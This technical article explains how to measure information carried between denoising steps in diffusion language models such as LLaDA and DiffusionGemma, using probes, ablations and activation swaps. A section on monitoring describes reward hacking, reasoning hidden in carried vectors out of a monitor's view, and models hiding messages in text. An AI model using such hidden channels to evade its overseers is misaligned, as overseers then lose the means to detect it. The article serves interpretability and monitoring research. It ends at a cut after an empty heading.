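# Measuring information that persists across denoising steps in diffusion language models

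## How diffusion language models pass information from one step to the next

A diffusion language model writes text by repeatedly revising a whole block of it. Most other language models add one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time to the end of the text and never change it afterwards. The diffusion method comes from image generation, where a neural network learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each pass. For text, the network starts from a block of placeholders or random tokens, called the canvas, and brings it closer to finished text with each pass. A denoising step is one full pass of the network followed by an update of the canvas. DiffusionGemma, an open model, revises canvases of 256 tokens and needs about 12 steps for each on average, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

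In the simplest diffusion language models, each denoising step passes only tokens to the next, so saving the tokens after every step captures all the information passed between steps. Other designs also pass vectors from inside the network, which people can't read directly as text. There is no standard way yet to measure how much later steps depend on these vectors.

### One sentence, filled in

Autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right, write the probability of a text as the product p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · p(x³ | x¹, x²) · …. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones, and a sampler picks one, which then stays fixed.

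A diffusion language model works on all positions together. Every position begins as a mask, a symbol meaning "not yet written". On each pass, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampler keeps a few of the predictions and masks the other positions again. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a trace of a model writing the end of one line, "breakfast every morning", and then a new line, "She bakes 4 eggs for her friends".

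| Pass | Network's top prediction for the new line | Committed tokens that the next pass receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | akes akes 4 4 for her her her | breakfast |
| 2 | She akes 4 her for her her | breakfast every |
| 3 | She bakes 4 eggs for her her | breakfast every morning |
| 4 | She bakes 4 eggs for her every | the same, and a line break |
| 5 | She bakes 4 eggs for her friends | everything up to "She bakes" |
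| 6 | She bakes 4 eggs for her friends | the same, and "for" |

"akes" is a fragment of "bakes", which this model splits into two tokens. On the third pass, the network's prediction was only one word short of the full sentence, but the fourth pass received none of that prediction. After the sixth pass, "for" was in place while "4 eggs" was still blank, which could not happen in a left-to-right model.

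### Masks, random tokens and vectors

Masked diffusion is the most common kind of diffusion language model, and its best-known examples are LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA by masking a random share of the tokens in each text and having the network restore them. Generation starts with all masks at time t = 1 and ends with all text at t = 0. At each step from t to a smaller value s, the network predicts the masked tokens, and the sampler masks a share s/t of those predictions again, usually the ones with the lowest probability. For example, it masks half of them again when moving from 0.5 to 0.25. The tokens left unmasked stay fixed for all later steps, which *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as a defining property of the method.

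Uniform-noise diffusion corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks. Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma on canvases in which each token had some probability of being replaced by a random one from the vocabulary, and generation starts from a canvas of 256 random tokens. At each step, the sampler accepts the least uncertain predictions and fills the other positions with new random tokens. Any token can change into any other, so later steps can revise accepted tokens until the canvas is finished and the model moves on to the next one. The log is harder to read than one with masks, which plainly mark the blanks, because a single snapshot of the canvas doesn't show which tokens the sampler has accepted and which are random.

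In continuous diffusion, the state passed from one step to the next is a set of vectors. *ELF* (Hu, Qiu et al., 2026) represents each position by an embedding, a vector that stands for a token in its context, and starts generation from pure random noise in place of the embeddings. At each step, the network takes the noisy vectors z and predicts the clean ones, x̂. The sampler then moves z part of the way there: z ← z + Δt · (x̂ − z)/(1 − t), where t here runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (text). The network converts the vectors into tokens only at the last step. An observer could decode the vectors into their most likely tokens at any point, but the next step would still start from the vectors.

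A diffusion language model trained with masks can be adapted to work with continuous vectors. *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) continued LLaDA's training for 1,000 steps on inputs with graded noise instead of masks. Each position in the original model holds either a token or a mask, while each position in the adapted model holds a soft vector that sharpens gradually and doesn't become a definite token until the end. Most continuous models are still small, and Yu and colleagues knew of none trained from scratch beyond moderate scale.

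### Six links between steps

The table lists six things that can connect one denoising step to the next. A reader can log the first three as text, and together with the prompt they make up the visible state. The other three are carried state, which consists of vectors or caches from an earlier step that the next step takes as input.

| Link | What the next step receives | In a standard masked model? |
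|---|---|---|
| Tokens | the tokens now on the canvas | yes |
| Mask pattern | which positions are still blank | yes |
| Step number | how far generation has got | yes, in the sampler |
| Self-conditioning | the previous pass's predictions, as vectors | no |
| Reused cache | stored results from an earlier pass | only with add-on speed-up methods |
| Purpose-built memory | vectors trained to carry information forward | no |

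When the sampler masks the least probable predictions, the mask pattern is a rough record of which predictions were uncertain in the previous pass. It holds one yes-or-no value per position and is fully visible.

LLaDA's network does not take the step number as an input; only the sampler uses it, to set how many tokens to mask. Omitting this input loses little. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonoyer, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier theoretical result that the correct prediction for a masked token depends on the revealed tokens and the mask pattern, not on the time itself. Continuous models such as ELF do feed the time to the network.

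Self-conditioning feeds the network's predictions from one pass into the next as an extra input. During ELF's training, the network received such a prediction half the time and zeros otherwise. During generation, the previous step has already computed the prediction, so using it adds almost no computation. DiffusionGemma uses a version of self-conditioning too. After each pass, it multiplies the probability of every token by that token's embedding and adds up the results, which gives one averaged vector per position. If the network gives "her" 60 per cent and "his" 40 per cent at some position, the vector is a 60–40 blend of their embeddings, while the canvas shows only one of the two words, or a random token if the sampler accepted neither.

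Random-token noise does not require this vector. In Google DeepMind's general account of the diffusion process, the canvas is the only input that changes. The particular architecture adds the vector because the sampler picks the tokens at all positions independently within a step, so neighbouring choices can clash. The feedback helps to counteract that.

Left-to-right models also use caches. They store the attention results ("keys and values") for every earlier token to save time. This cache adds no information, because the stored results depend only on tokens that will never change, and the network could recompute them from the text. In LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so one newly committed token alters the results everywhere. Nie and colleagues therefore described LLaDA as incompatible with this kind of caching. Later methods, including dLLM-Cache and Fast-dLLM, still reuse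 stored results, on the grounds that activations change little from step to step. A step that does so uses values computed from an older canvas. DiffusionGemma's cache of the prompt stays the same throughout the work on one canvas, so it carries the context but nothing from one step to the next.

Purpose-built memory exists mainly in research models such as MetaState and Relay, whose developers trained vectors specifically to survive from step to step.

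### What ordinary masked sampling throws away

Take away the optional links and the update of a standard masked model is

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ),

the probability of the next canvas given the current one, where the index counts down towards the finished text. Inside the step, the network turns the canvas xₜ into activations hₜ, the vectors its layers compute at each position. It converts the last layer's activations into token probabilities, and the sampler turns those into the next canvas, xₜ₋₁. Then the program discards hₜ. The following pass starts from xₜ₋₁ and has no access to anything else that the earlier pass computed.

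In LLaDA, the final activation at a single position is a vector of 4,096 numbers, but only one token or a mask passes to the next step for that position. Xia and colleagues call this the Information Island issue, and Rozonoyer and colleagues call it the hard reset. A companion post to Rozonoyer and colleagues' paper, UMass IESL's *Learned Relay Representations*, gives "sampling wall" as another name for related observations.

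Xia and colleagues argue that discarding activations between steps does damage, because the network must work out a result again on the next pass, from a different pattern of masks, and may get a different result. As evidence, they followed LLaDA through 256 steps on a set of school mathematics problems. Its final answer was right on 63 per cent of them, but its full prediction was right at one or more steps on 79 per cent. Discarded activations may well explain part of this 16-point gap. But the higher figure counts any correct prediction along the way, including lucky ones, and a right answer can also turn wrong because the sampler has since committed a bad token, so the gap doesn't show how much discarded activations contribute.

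There is also reason to think that the loss is often small. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA's final activations at consecutive steps on ten mathematics problems and found cosine similarities of roughly 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Zhong and colleagues take this as a reason to carry the old activations forward, since they are close to what the next step needs. But LLaDA reached that similarity with only the tokens and masks linking the steps. The next pass had nearly the same canvas to work from and recomputed nearly the same vectors. It remains unclear whether the small remaining difference includes something that matters, such as a half-finished calculation.

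### Why the question matters for monitoring

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can read it for signs of trouble. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, point out that reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its task is scored, is often apparent only in that text. Monitors also do much better in tests when they can read the reasoning.

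A left-to-right model has to write out long reasoning as text, because its network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass and tokens are the main way to carry a result into the next. A vector passed between denoising steps can also carry results, without their appearing in the text. Engels and colleagues give the example of DiffusionGemma weighing several options for one token without any of this being visible in its chain of thought. Finding out whether a model uses the vector for more than that requires experiments that examine more than its tokens.

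Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure of how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the result of the one before, that a model can run without passing through an interpretable intermediate state. The user of the measure has to specify which states count as interpretable.

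Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. For a diffusion model, it depends almost entirely on whether the information passed between denoising steps counts as interpretable. If only the canvas passes between steps and it counts as interpretable, the depth is that of a single pass, however many steps there are. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) places LLaDA and Dream in this group, and puts continuous models and DiffusionGemma among the designs with substantially higher depth. Engels and colleagues argue that DiffusionGemma's vectors translate well enough into tokens to count as interpretable, which reduces its depth from 28.6 times that of the equivalent left-to-right model to 1.1 times. Sheffield and colleagues think such translation is worthwhile but expect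 it to become less effective as models grow.

Both groups agree that a shallow depth does not make the text easy to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a chain of thought often explains the reasoning, and that text diffusion models may lose this quality even at a similar depth. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the intermediate canvases will look garbled because the model works on all parts of the text at once, and that heavy reinforcement learning would make this worse.

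## What counts as hidden information, and three ways to test for it

Take a run just after one denoising step has finished. The next step receives the visible state, v, and in some models also a carried state, h, such as DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors. Let y stand for whatever the model produces from then on, which could mean the next canvas or the final answer. The carried state holds hidden information if someone who already knows v could predict y better by knowing h as well. The question is therefore whether

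p(y | v, h) = p(y | v)

for every h that can occur alongside v. Where the equality holds, a log of the text is as good a basis for predicting the rest of the run as a full copy of the model's memory. Where it fails, two runs can show the same text and still have different chances of reaching a given answer.

For a standard masked model the equality holds automatically, because h is empty. For other models, the conditional mutual information measures how badly the equality fails:

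I(y; h | v) = average over runs of log₂ [ p(y | v, h) / p(y | v) ]

This is the number of bits by which h improves the prediction of y beyond what v already provides. One bit is the information needed to determine the result of a fair coin toss. The quantity is zero exactly when the equality holds for every combination of v and h that occurs in the runs. Combinations that never occur don't affect it, which causes problems.

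### Where the visible state ends

I(y; h | v) has no definite value until someone decides what v contains. DiffusionGemma allows at least three choices.

If v contains only the committed tokens, the random tokens at all other positions count as hidden information, even though they are noise. The network reads them, so they affect the next pass, but the sampler drew them at random, and they can't hold the result of an earlier calculation.

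If v contains the whole canvas, what remains is the set of self-conditioning vectors.

If v also contains the network's logged predictions, some or all of the vectors move to the visible side. A log of every token probability would let anyone calculate the vectors, so nothing would remain hidden in the formal sense. A log of the top few predictions leaves a remainder. For any quantity L that can be computed from h,

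I(y; h | v) = I(y; L | v) + I(y; h | v, L).

Adding L to the log therefore reduces the hidden information by exactly the information L provides about y. A developer could bring the total to zero this way without changing the model, so a total of zero is reassuring only if someone can understand the log.

That is not guaranteed even for a short list of top predictions. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Classifiers given only the scores for "yes" and "no" could mostly recover things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. With more of the top scores, they could also recover the sphere's size and material, which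 the question did not mention, and to some degree the other objects in the picture. Nobody would notice these facts by looking at a list of likely words. It is safer to count only the canvas as visible state, and to treat logged predictions as a translation of the carried state that still needs checking.

### Why the formula can give zero when the vector matters

If someone runs the same prompt with the same random seed a thousand times, the vectors at step 5 are the same each time, apart from rounding. Something that never varies carries no information, so I(y; h | v) is zero, however the network uses the vectors. Yet inserting different vectors by hand might have changed the answer.

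Varying the seed helps only partly. Engels and colleagues explain that DiffusionGemma's vectors start as zeros and that fixed arithmetic produces each later set from the prompt, the canvas and the previous vectors. Anyone who has saved every canvas could therefore recompute the current vectors. If v includes that whole history, the formula gives zero for any model with this design, even one that depends heavily on its vectors. If v includes only the current canvas, the result can be positive, but estimating it from ordinary logs would take many runs that reached the same canvas with different vectors, and two runs will rarely agree on all 256 tokens by chance.

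Conditional mutual information can be zero even when one variable strongly influences another, a problem statisticians knew well before diffusion language models existed. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which X influences Y, and a third variable Z influences both. If X is a copy of Z, then I(X; Y | Z) is zero however strongly X influences Y, because knowing Z leaves nothing to learn from X. Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between two time series, has the same defect. It is zero for two series that copy each other's last value, even though they completely determine each other's values.

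Janzing and colleagues proved that conditional mutual information never exceeds their own measure of causal strength, so it can only underestimate that strength, and a value of zero does not rule out that the next step depends on h. A positive value is good evidence that it does, as long as v includes all the other inputs. If v leaves out the step number, for example, h may appear to matter only because it contains information about the step number.

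Their own measure cuts the link between cause and outcome. They replace X with a value drawn at random from its usual distribution, regardless of Z, and calculate how far the distribution of outcomes moves. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often and benefit from it less, and cutting the link means handing out the same number of doses at random. For a diffusion model, it would mean running the next step with vectors from other runs, which requires an experiment and not just a calculation on logs.

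The experimenter must still choose which values of h to try, and how often. In a city where hardly anyone smokes, smoking has little actual influence on lung cancer but a large potential one. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) makes this distinction and measures potential influence by giving every value of the cause equal weight. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) extends the idea to cases with a third variable, using a distribution that the experimenter fixes in advance. Janzing and colleagues preferred actual influence, because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. Potential influence seems more relevant for monitoring, since a model could use a hidden channel only rarely, but in the cases that matter.

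### Usable information

A vector could in principle be recomputed from old canvases, but the next denoising step receives it already computed. Ordinary information theory can't express this difference because it doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's classical theory, the coded messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An observer without that power learns next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of predictors Q that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about y that remains after seeing x is

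H_Q(y | x) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in Q achieves,

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true y after seeing x. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that x brings:

I_Q(x → y) = H_Q(y) − H_Q(y | x).

If Q contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller Q, computation can create information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it adds a lot of information for a reader who couldn't have decrypted it. Similarly, a carried vector adds no Shannon information to a full record of the earlier canvases, but computing it from that record takes one pass of a large network for every step so far.

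Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) turned this into a practical method in *Conditional probing*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Hewitt and colleagues train two, one on a baseline b together with the activations and one on b with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in performance estimates how much usable information the activations add beyond b.

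Comparing a probe trained on the activations alone with one trained on b alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose the activations record a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe trained on the word alone would be more accurate, even though the activations contain exactly the information the word lacks. A carried vector could easily be like this, because the next step receives the canvas anyway and the vector doesn't have to duplicate it.

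The correction can change conclusions. In ELMo, an older language model, the plain comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in one layer and 0.16 in the next. Conditioning on the word embeddings changed these figures to 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information already available from the word alone. For sentiment, conditioning made hardly any difference.

In a diffusion model, b has to represent the visible state, and a crude b would overstate how much hidden information the carried vector holds. If b is just a list of token embeddings, anything in the vector that takes some computation to extract from the text counts as hidden, including things that the next pass would compute anyway. A stricter b would be the activations that the network produces from the same canvas with the carried vector set to zero. Any gain over that baseline comes from information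 that recomputation does not supply, at least in a form that the probe can use.

### Probe, ablation and swap

Conditional probing still measures what a probe can extract, but the network may extract something else or nothing. Testing what the network extracts requires changing its inputs.

**A probe can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it.** Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe may also respond to something correlated with the property, or memorise its training examples. A standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe fails, the information may still be present, because the probe may be too simple to find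 it.

**An ablation shows that an input matters.** The experimenter removes the carried state, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how much the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, so this can push a network into a condition it never encountered in training. Self-conditioning is a partial exception because DiffusionGemma receives all zeros at the first step of every canvas, but zeros alongside a nearly finished canvas may still be unfamiliar to it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a useful control for a vision model, which is to compare the ablation with a random disturbance of the same size at the same place.

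An ablation can also remove a single property. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher trains a probe to find the direction w that encodes the property and subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, although the subtraction can also damage other information or leave some of the target information behind. If performance doesn't drop, the network may have another copy of the information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", parts of a network that take over when an experimenter disables the part that normally does the job. In one case, backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost performance.

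**A swap tests whether the network uses the specific content of its carried vectors.** The experimenter finds or constructs two runs with the same visible state but different carried states, gives one run the other's vectors, and compares what follows. Because the visible state is the same, any difference larger than the noise floor (the difference between two runs that ought to be identical) must come from the vectors. An ablation can't show this, because a network might fail without a vector but work equally well with any typical one.

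The method comes from activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher copies some activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Copying from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would show where the network stores the language, because the landmark is the same in both prompts. Similarly, copying between two carried states that differ only in whether a half-finished sum came to 12 or 15 would test whether the network uses that number.

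Swaps can also mislead, because the inserted vector may not match the canvas it now accompanies. Swapping only one direction within the vector may also act through a route that the network doesn't normally use, a risk that *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) notes, citing earlier work. Swapping whole vectors from real runs reduces this second risk.

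Khemais also proved, for a simplified network, that swaps and ablations measure different things. Suppose two components each add −1 to a score on one input and +3 on another, and the sign of the total decides the answer. On the first input the total is −2. Removing either component changes the total to −1, which leaves the answer the same. Replacing either component's value with its value from the other input changes the total to +2, which flips the answer. Ablation measures how much a component contributes on this input, while a swap measures how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, and neither quantity bounds the other.

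### A worked example with one hidden bit

Suppose the carried state h is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the visible text gives no clue to it. The model answers 0 or 1, and its answer matches h 90 per cent of the time, whichever value h has. The probability of answering 1 is therefore 0.9 when h = 1 and 0.1 when h = 0. For a two-way choice, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is the difference between these probabilities, which is 0.8 here. The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

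The information that the answer carries about h is the uncertainty about the answer when h is unknown minus the uncertainty when h is known. When h is unknown, the two answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. When h is known, the uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The answer therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about h.

If h were 1 in 99 per cent of runs, the information would fall to about 0.025 bits, and with a fixed prompt and seed it would be zero. The distance would stay at 0.8 in both cases, because it depends only on what the model does with each value, not how often each value occurs.

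If a model ignores h and answers at random, a probe on h still scores 100 per cent, because an earlier pass worked out the bit and left it there. Conditional probing for the bit doesn't help either, because h contains one bit that the text lacks. Swapping h, by contrast, has no effect. Probing for the model's later answer instead of the bit also gives the right result here, since the gain over the text is zero for the model that ignores h and 0.53 bits for the model that reads it. This probe can still mislead, for example if h contains a conclusion that the network would have reached again from the text.

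In a third model, h duplicates a visible token that shows the bit. The model answers from h when h is present, and from the token when h is set to zero. Ablating h doesn't change the answer, because the token gives the same one. The conditional mutual information is also zero, because v determines h. Only a swap, which sets h to 1 while the token still shows 0, shows that the model reads h.

| | Model reads h | Model ignores h | Model reads h, which duplicates a token |
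|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gain over the text when probing for the bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| I(answer; h given the text) | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Answer matches the bit, normal run | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| The same with h set to zero | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Distance between outputs after a swap | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The 50 per cent for the first model in the ablation row assumes that it guesses when it gets no bit.

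Swapping in only one direction can also miss a duplicate, so it is safer to swap in both. Suppose the third model instead answered 1 whenever either h or the token showed 1. If the token shows 1, changing h to 0 doesn't affect the answer, but if the token shows 0, changing h to 1 does. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same either-or case as a reason not to treat the two directions of patching as symmetric.

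### Whether people can read the content

All three tests could give a positive result for a vector that no person can interpret. For example, a swap would work as well on an encrypted bit, as long as the network could decrypt it. Whether people can read the information is a separate question, and it applies to text as well as to vectors.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that a monitor can gain from reading a model's written reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. This condition isn't sufficient, because the reasoning may be informative about the output but reveal nothing about the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Even when the reasoning contains the relevant information, a real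 monitor may fail to work out what output it leads to, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or foresee the output but misjudge it, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for written reasoning, because current models are poor at hiding messages in text. The information gap is the obvious worry for a vector carried between denoising steps, because the network learned in training how to use the vector and an outside reader did not.

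Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether an intermediate state counts as interpretable. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that state alone, and to search hard for questions they can't answer. The other is to ask what training pushed the state towards. Training a state to imitate human writing gives some reason to expect people to understand it, but that reason weakens as training adds other goals, such as solving hard problems. DiffusionGemma's vectors are blends of word embeddings, so they have some connection to language. A memory vector trained purely to improve later predictions has no such connection, so it would need to pass the question-answering test.

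## LLaDA and Dream without any added memory

With their ordinary sampler, LLaDA and Dream start each pass from only the prompt and the current canvas. Tests for hidden information should therefore find none, which makes these models a good negative control. If a swap test detects hidden information in LLaDA, the test is faulty and its result on DiffusionGemma is unreliable.

### Two runs forced onto the same canvas

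Ordinary masked generation obeys

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, xₜ₊₁, …, x_T) = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ),

where x_T is the fully masked starting canvas. Once the current canvas is known, the earlier ones add nothing. To check this, an experimenter can run the model twice on one prompt with different random seeds, stop both runs at the same step and copy the first run's canvas into the second. The next pass should then give the same probabilities at every masked position in both runs, up to the noise floor. Feeding one canvas through the network twice measures that floor.

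Only the first pass after the copy gives a clean comparison. GPUs can round differently when the batch size changes, and when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the sampler writes. Once that happens, the canvases differ, and the runs diverge for a reason visible in the log.

In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) ran a similar check on LLaDA-Instruct, the version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions. They recorded complete runs, rebuilt the canvas at an intermediate step and let the model continue from its tokens alone. The resumed run matched the recorded one exactly in all 3,388 comparisons, so the noise floor in their set-up was zero, and the tokens and the sampler's settings were enough to determine the rest of the run.

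### Seeds and samplers with a memory of their own

The random number generator also has a state that advances at each step and never appears on the canvas. In another check, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys restarted 1,787 saved runs, drew 24 random continuations for each with the original seeds, and reproduced the recorded success rates every time. With fresh seeds, continuations from the same canvas can differ even with no hidden information to distinguish them. A swap test should therefore compare probabilities, or give both runs the same random draws after the swap.

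Some samplers keep the network's earlier predictions and use them later. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the answer from the network's full prediction at each step t, gives it a weight f(t), and chooses the answer with the largest total weight. One version gives later steps more weight because they are usually more accurate. This vote doesn't change any canvas, so the run would still pass the control, although the reported answer depends on predictions that never reached the next step.

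*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) describes Stability-Weighted Decoding as a sampler that measures how much the predicted probabilities changed between consecutive steps and uses this to decide which tokens to commit. Two runs with the same canvas would get the same predictions from the network, but the sampler might commit different tokens because the previous probabilities differed. Those probabilities are carried state, even though only the sampler reads them, so a log of the run would have to include them.

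Versions of LLaDA and Dream that reuse cached results are not negative controls either. Many published results come from these versions, including Xia and colleagues' benchmark scores, which were obtained with Fast-dLLM's cache.

### Answers that appear long before the end

Even without added memory, these models often predict the right answer long before they finish writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tested LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. At every step they recorded the most probable token at each position, whether or not the sampler kept it. These tokens matched the correct answer within the first half of the steps for up to 97 per cent of GSM8K problems and 99 per cent of MMLU questions.

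Those figures come from the most favourable sampler settings. On GSM8K the results varied widely:

| How the sampler chose which predictions to mask again | "Answer:" added as a suffix | Right answer seen by a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Least confident first | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| At random | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |

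Besides using a different masking rule, the random setting sampled all 256 positions together, while the other filled blocks of 32 from left to right. Halfway through a left-to-right run, the last 128 positions were still blank, and a worked solution usually ends with its answer. Adding the suffix "Answer:", which marks a place for the solution, tripled the halfway figure without any change to the network. How early an answer becomes readable therefore depends heavily on the visible tokens.

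Li and colleagues counted only runs whose final output contained the correct answer, so the table omits runs that reached the right answer and then lost it. They also recorded the first step at which the prediction matched the correct answer, so a prediction that kept switching among the four options of an MMLU question could have matched early by luck. Switching was probably not the main cause of early matches, because they found that answer tokens changed far less often than reasoning tokens and tended to settle earlier.

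Prophet, a method for finishing early, uses this finding. At each step, it averages the gap between the highest and second-highest scores over the answer positions. Once the average passes a threshold, which falls as the run goes on, Prophet fills all the remaining masks at once. This cut the number of steps by up to 3.4 times on LLaDA and Dream with little loss of quality.

Prophet takes the answer from the pass that computed it and writes it directly onto the canvas, so it doesn't need memory carried between steps. Under ordinary sampling, an answer that remains the top prediction for a hundred steps may have been computed separately at each step from similar canvases.

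Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model's answers steadier without adding any memory. They rewarded the model for varying its answer less from step to step, with no reward for correct answers. Results on Countdown, a number puzzle, improved by 24.7 per cent on average. The trained model still passed only tokens from one step to the next, so steady predictions are not evidence that a model carries other information between steps.

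### Right at some step, wrong at the end

The comparison by Xia and colleagues includes the runs that Li and colleagues left out. On a subset of GSM8K, LLaDA-Instruct was right at some step on 79 per cent of problems and right at the end on 63 per cent. The gap opened early. Averaged over the first 85 of the 256 steps, the current prediction was right on 32 per cent of problems, while 46 per cent had been right at that step or an earlier one. Over the last 86 steps, these averages were 61 and 78 per cent.

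This is evidence that information is lost. In the 16 per cent of problems that make up the gap, the network computed the right answer at some step, but the run finished with a wrong one. What the later steps received was not enough to preserve the answer, so none of these runs shows an answer being carried forward. The runs that were right early and stayed right don't show this either, because each pass could have found the answer again from the prompt and the canvas.

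Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a shorter setting, with 128-token answers generated in 64 steps. On GSM8K, LLaDA-Instruct predicted the correct answer at some step on 80.5 per cent of problems, but its final answer was correct on 68.5 per cent. In one example, it predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but its final answer at step 64 was 2.

Their voting method could use all of these intermediate answers, yet it improved LLaDA-Instruct's accuracy by only 1.5 per cent on average across their benchmarks. This suggests that many of the right answers appeared only briefly and that the wrong ones got more votes. A memory of past answers alone would probably close only a small part of the gap. Xia and colleagues' own memory modules narrowed it by three points.

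### Reading progress, layers and topics from the activations

An ordinary masked model receives no step number, but how far generation has progressed can be inferred from its activations. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. The probes could reliably recover denoising progress across layers. Shifting the activations along the directions associated with progress then predictably changed the model's confidence and the entropy of its predictions (how widely probability is spread over different tokens). This second experiment matters more because it is evidence that the network uses the signal, which a probe alone can't provide.

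The network can estimate its progress through denoising from the current canvas at every step, without storing a count. The number of masks falls on a schedule, so the fraction of the canvas that is still masked gives a good estimate of the time. If an identical canvas appeared at step 10 of one run and step 50 of another, the network would compute identical activations, and the probe would give the same reading for both.

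The logit lens shows which tokens a network already favours partway through a single pass, by feeding the activations from an intermediate layer directly to the output layer. Zhong and colleagues applied it to LLaDA-Instruct's 32 layers over 64 steps on ten GSM8K problems, and compared the results with the model's final text. The early layers predicted little of that text and the late layers much more, at both blank and filled positions.

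This is what one would expect from a network that starts each pass from bare tokens. Although the last layer's activations were nearly the same from one step to the next, the early layers did not begin with a finished prediction. The early layers were also essential. When Zhong and colleagues skipped the first four, accuracy fell from 70 per cent to zero, whereas skipping four middle layers reduced it to 30 per cent. The test used only ten problems, so each one changes accuracy by ten percentage points and only large differences mean much. The lens can also miss information that early layers hold in a form the output layer can't decode.

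Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, tracked broader properties of the text. They used a version of the logit lens to help choose layers, then trained sparse autoencoders on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable properties such as a sports topic or a positive tone. The researchers divided each run into eight equal parts and measured when these features grew. In LLaDA's deepest layer, about 72 per cent of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth, against 27 to 35 per cent for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last two eighths, at every layer, perhaps because Dream was built from a left-to-right model.

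LLaDA and Dream both carry information between steps through tokens and masks, but their features develop on very different schedules. The timing is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a hidden memory. Much of a feature's growth may follow from the canvas, since a text about football contains more words about football as the sampler fills it in.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order for individual words in LLaDA. Simple probes recovered coarse linguistic labels more easily than the exact word. This pattern held across three random seeds, but the study covered only one model and one collection of texts.

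### Blank positions as working space

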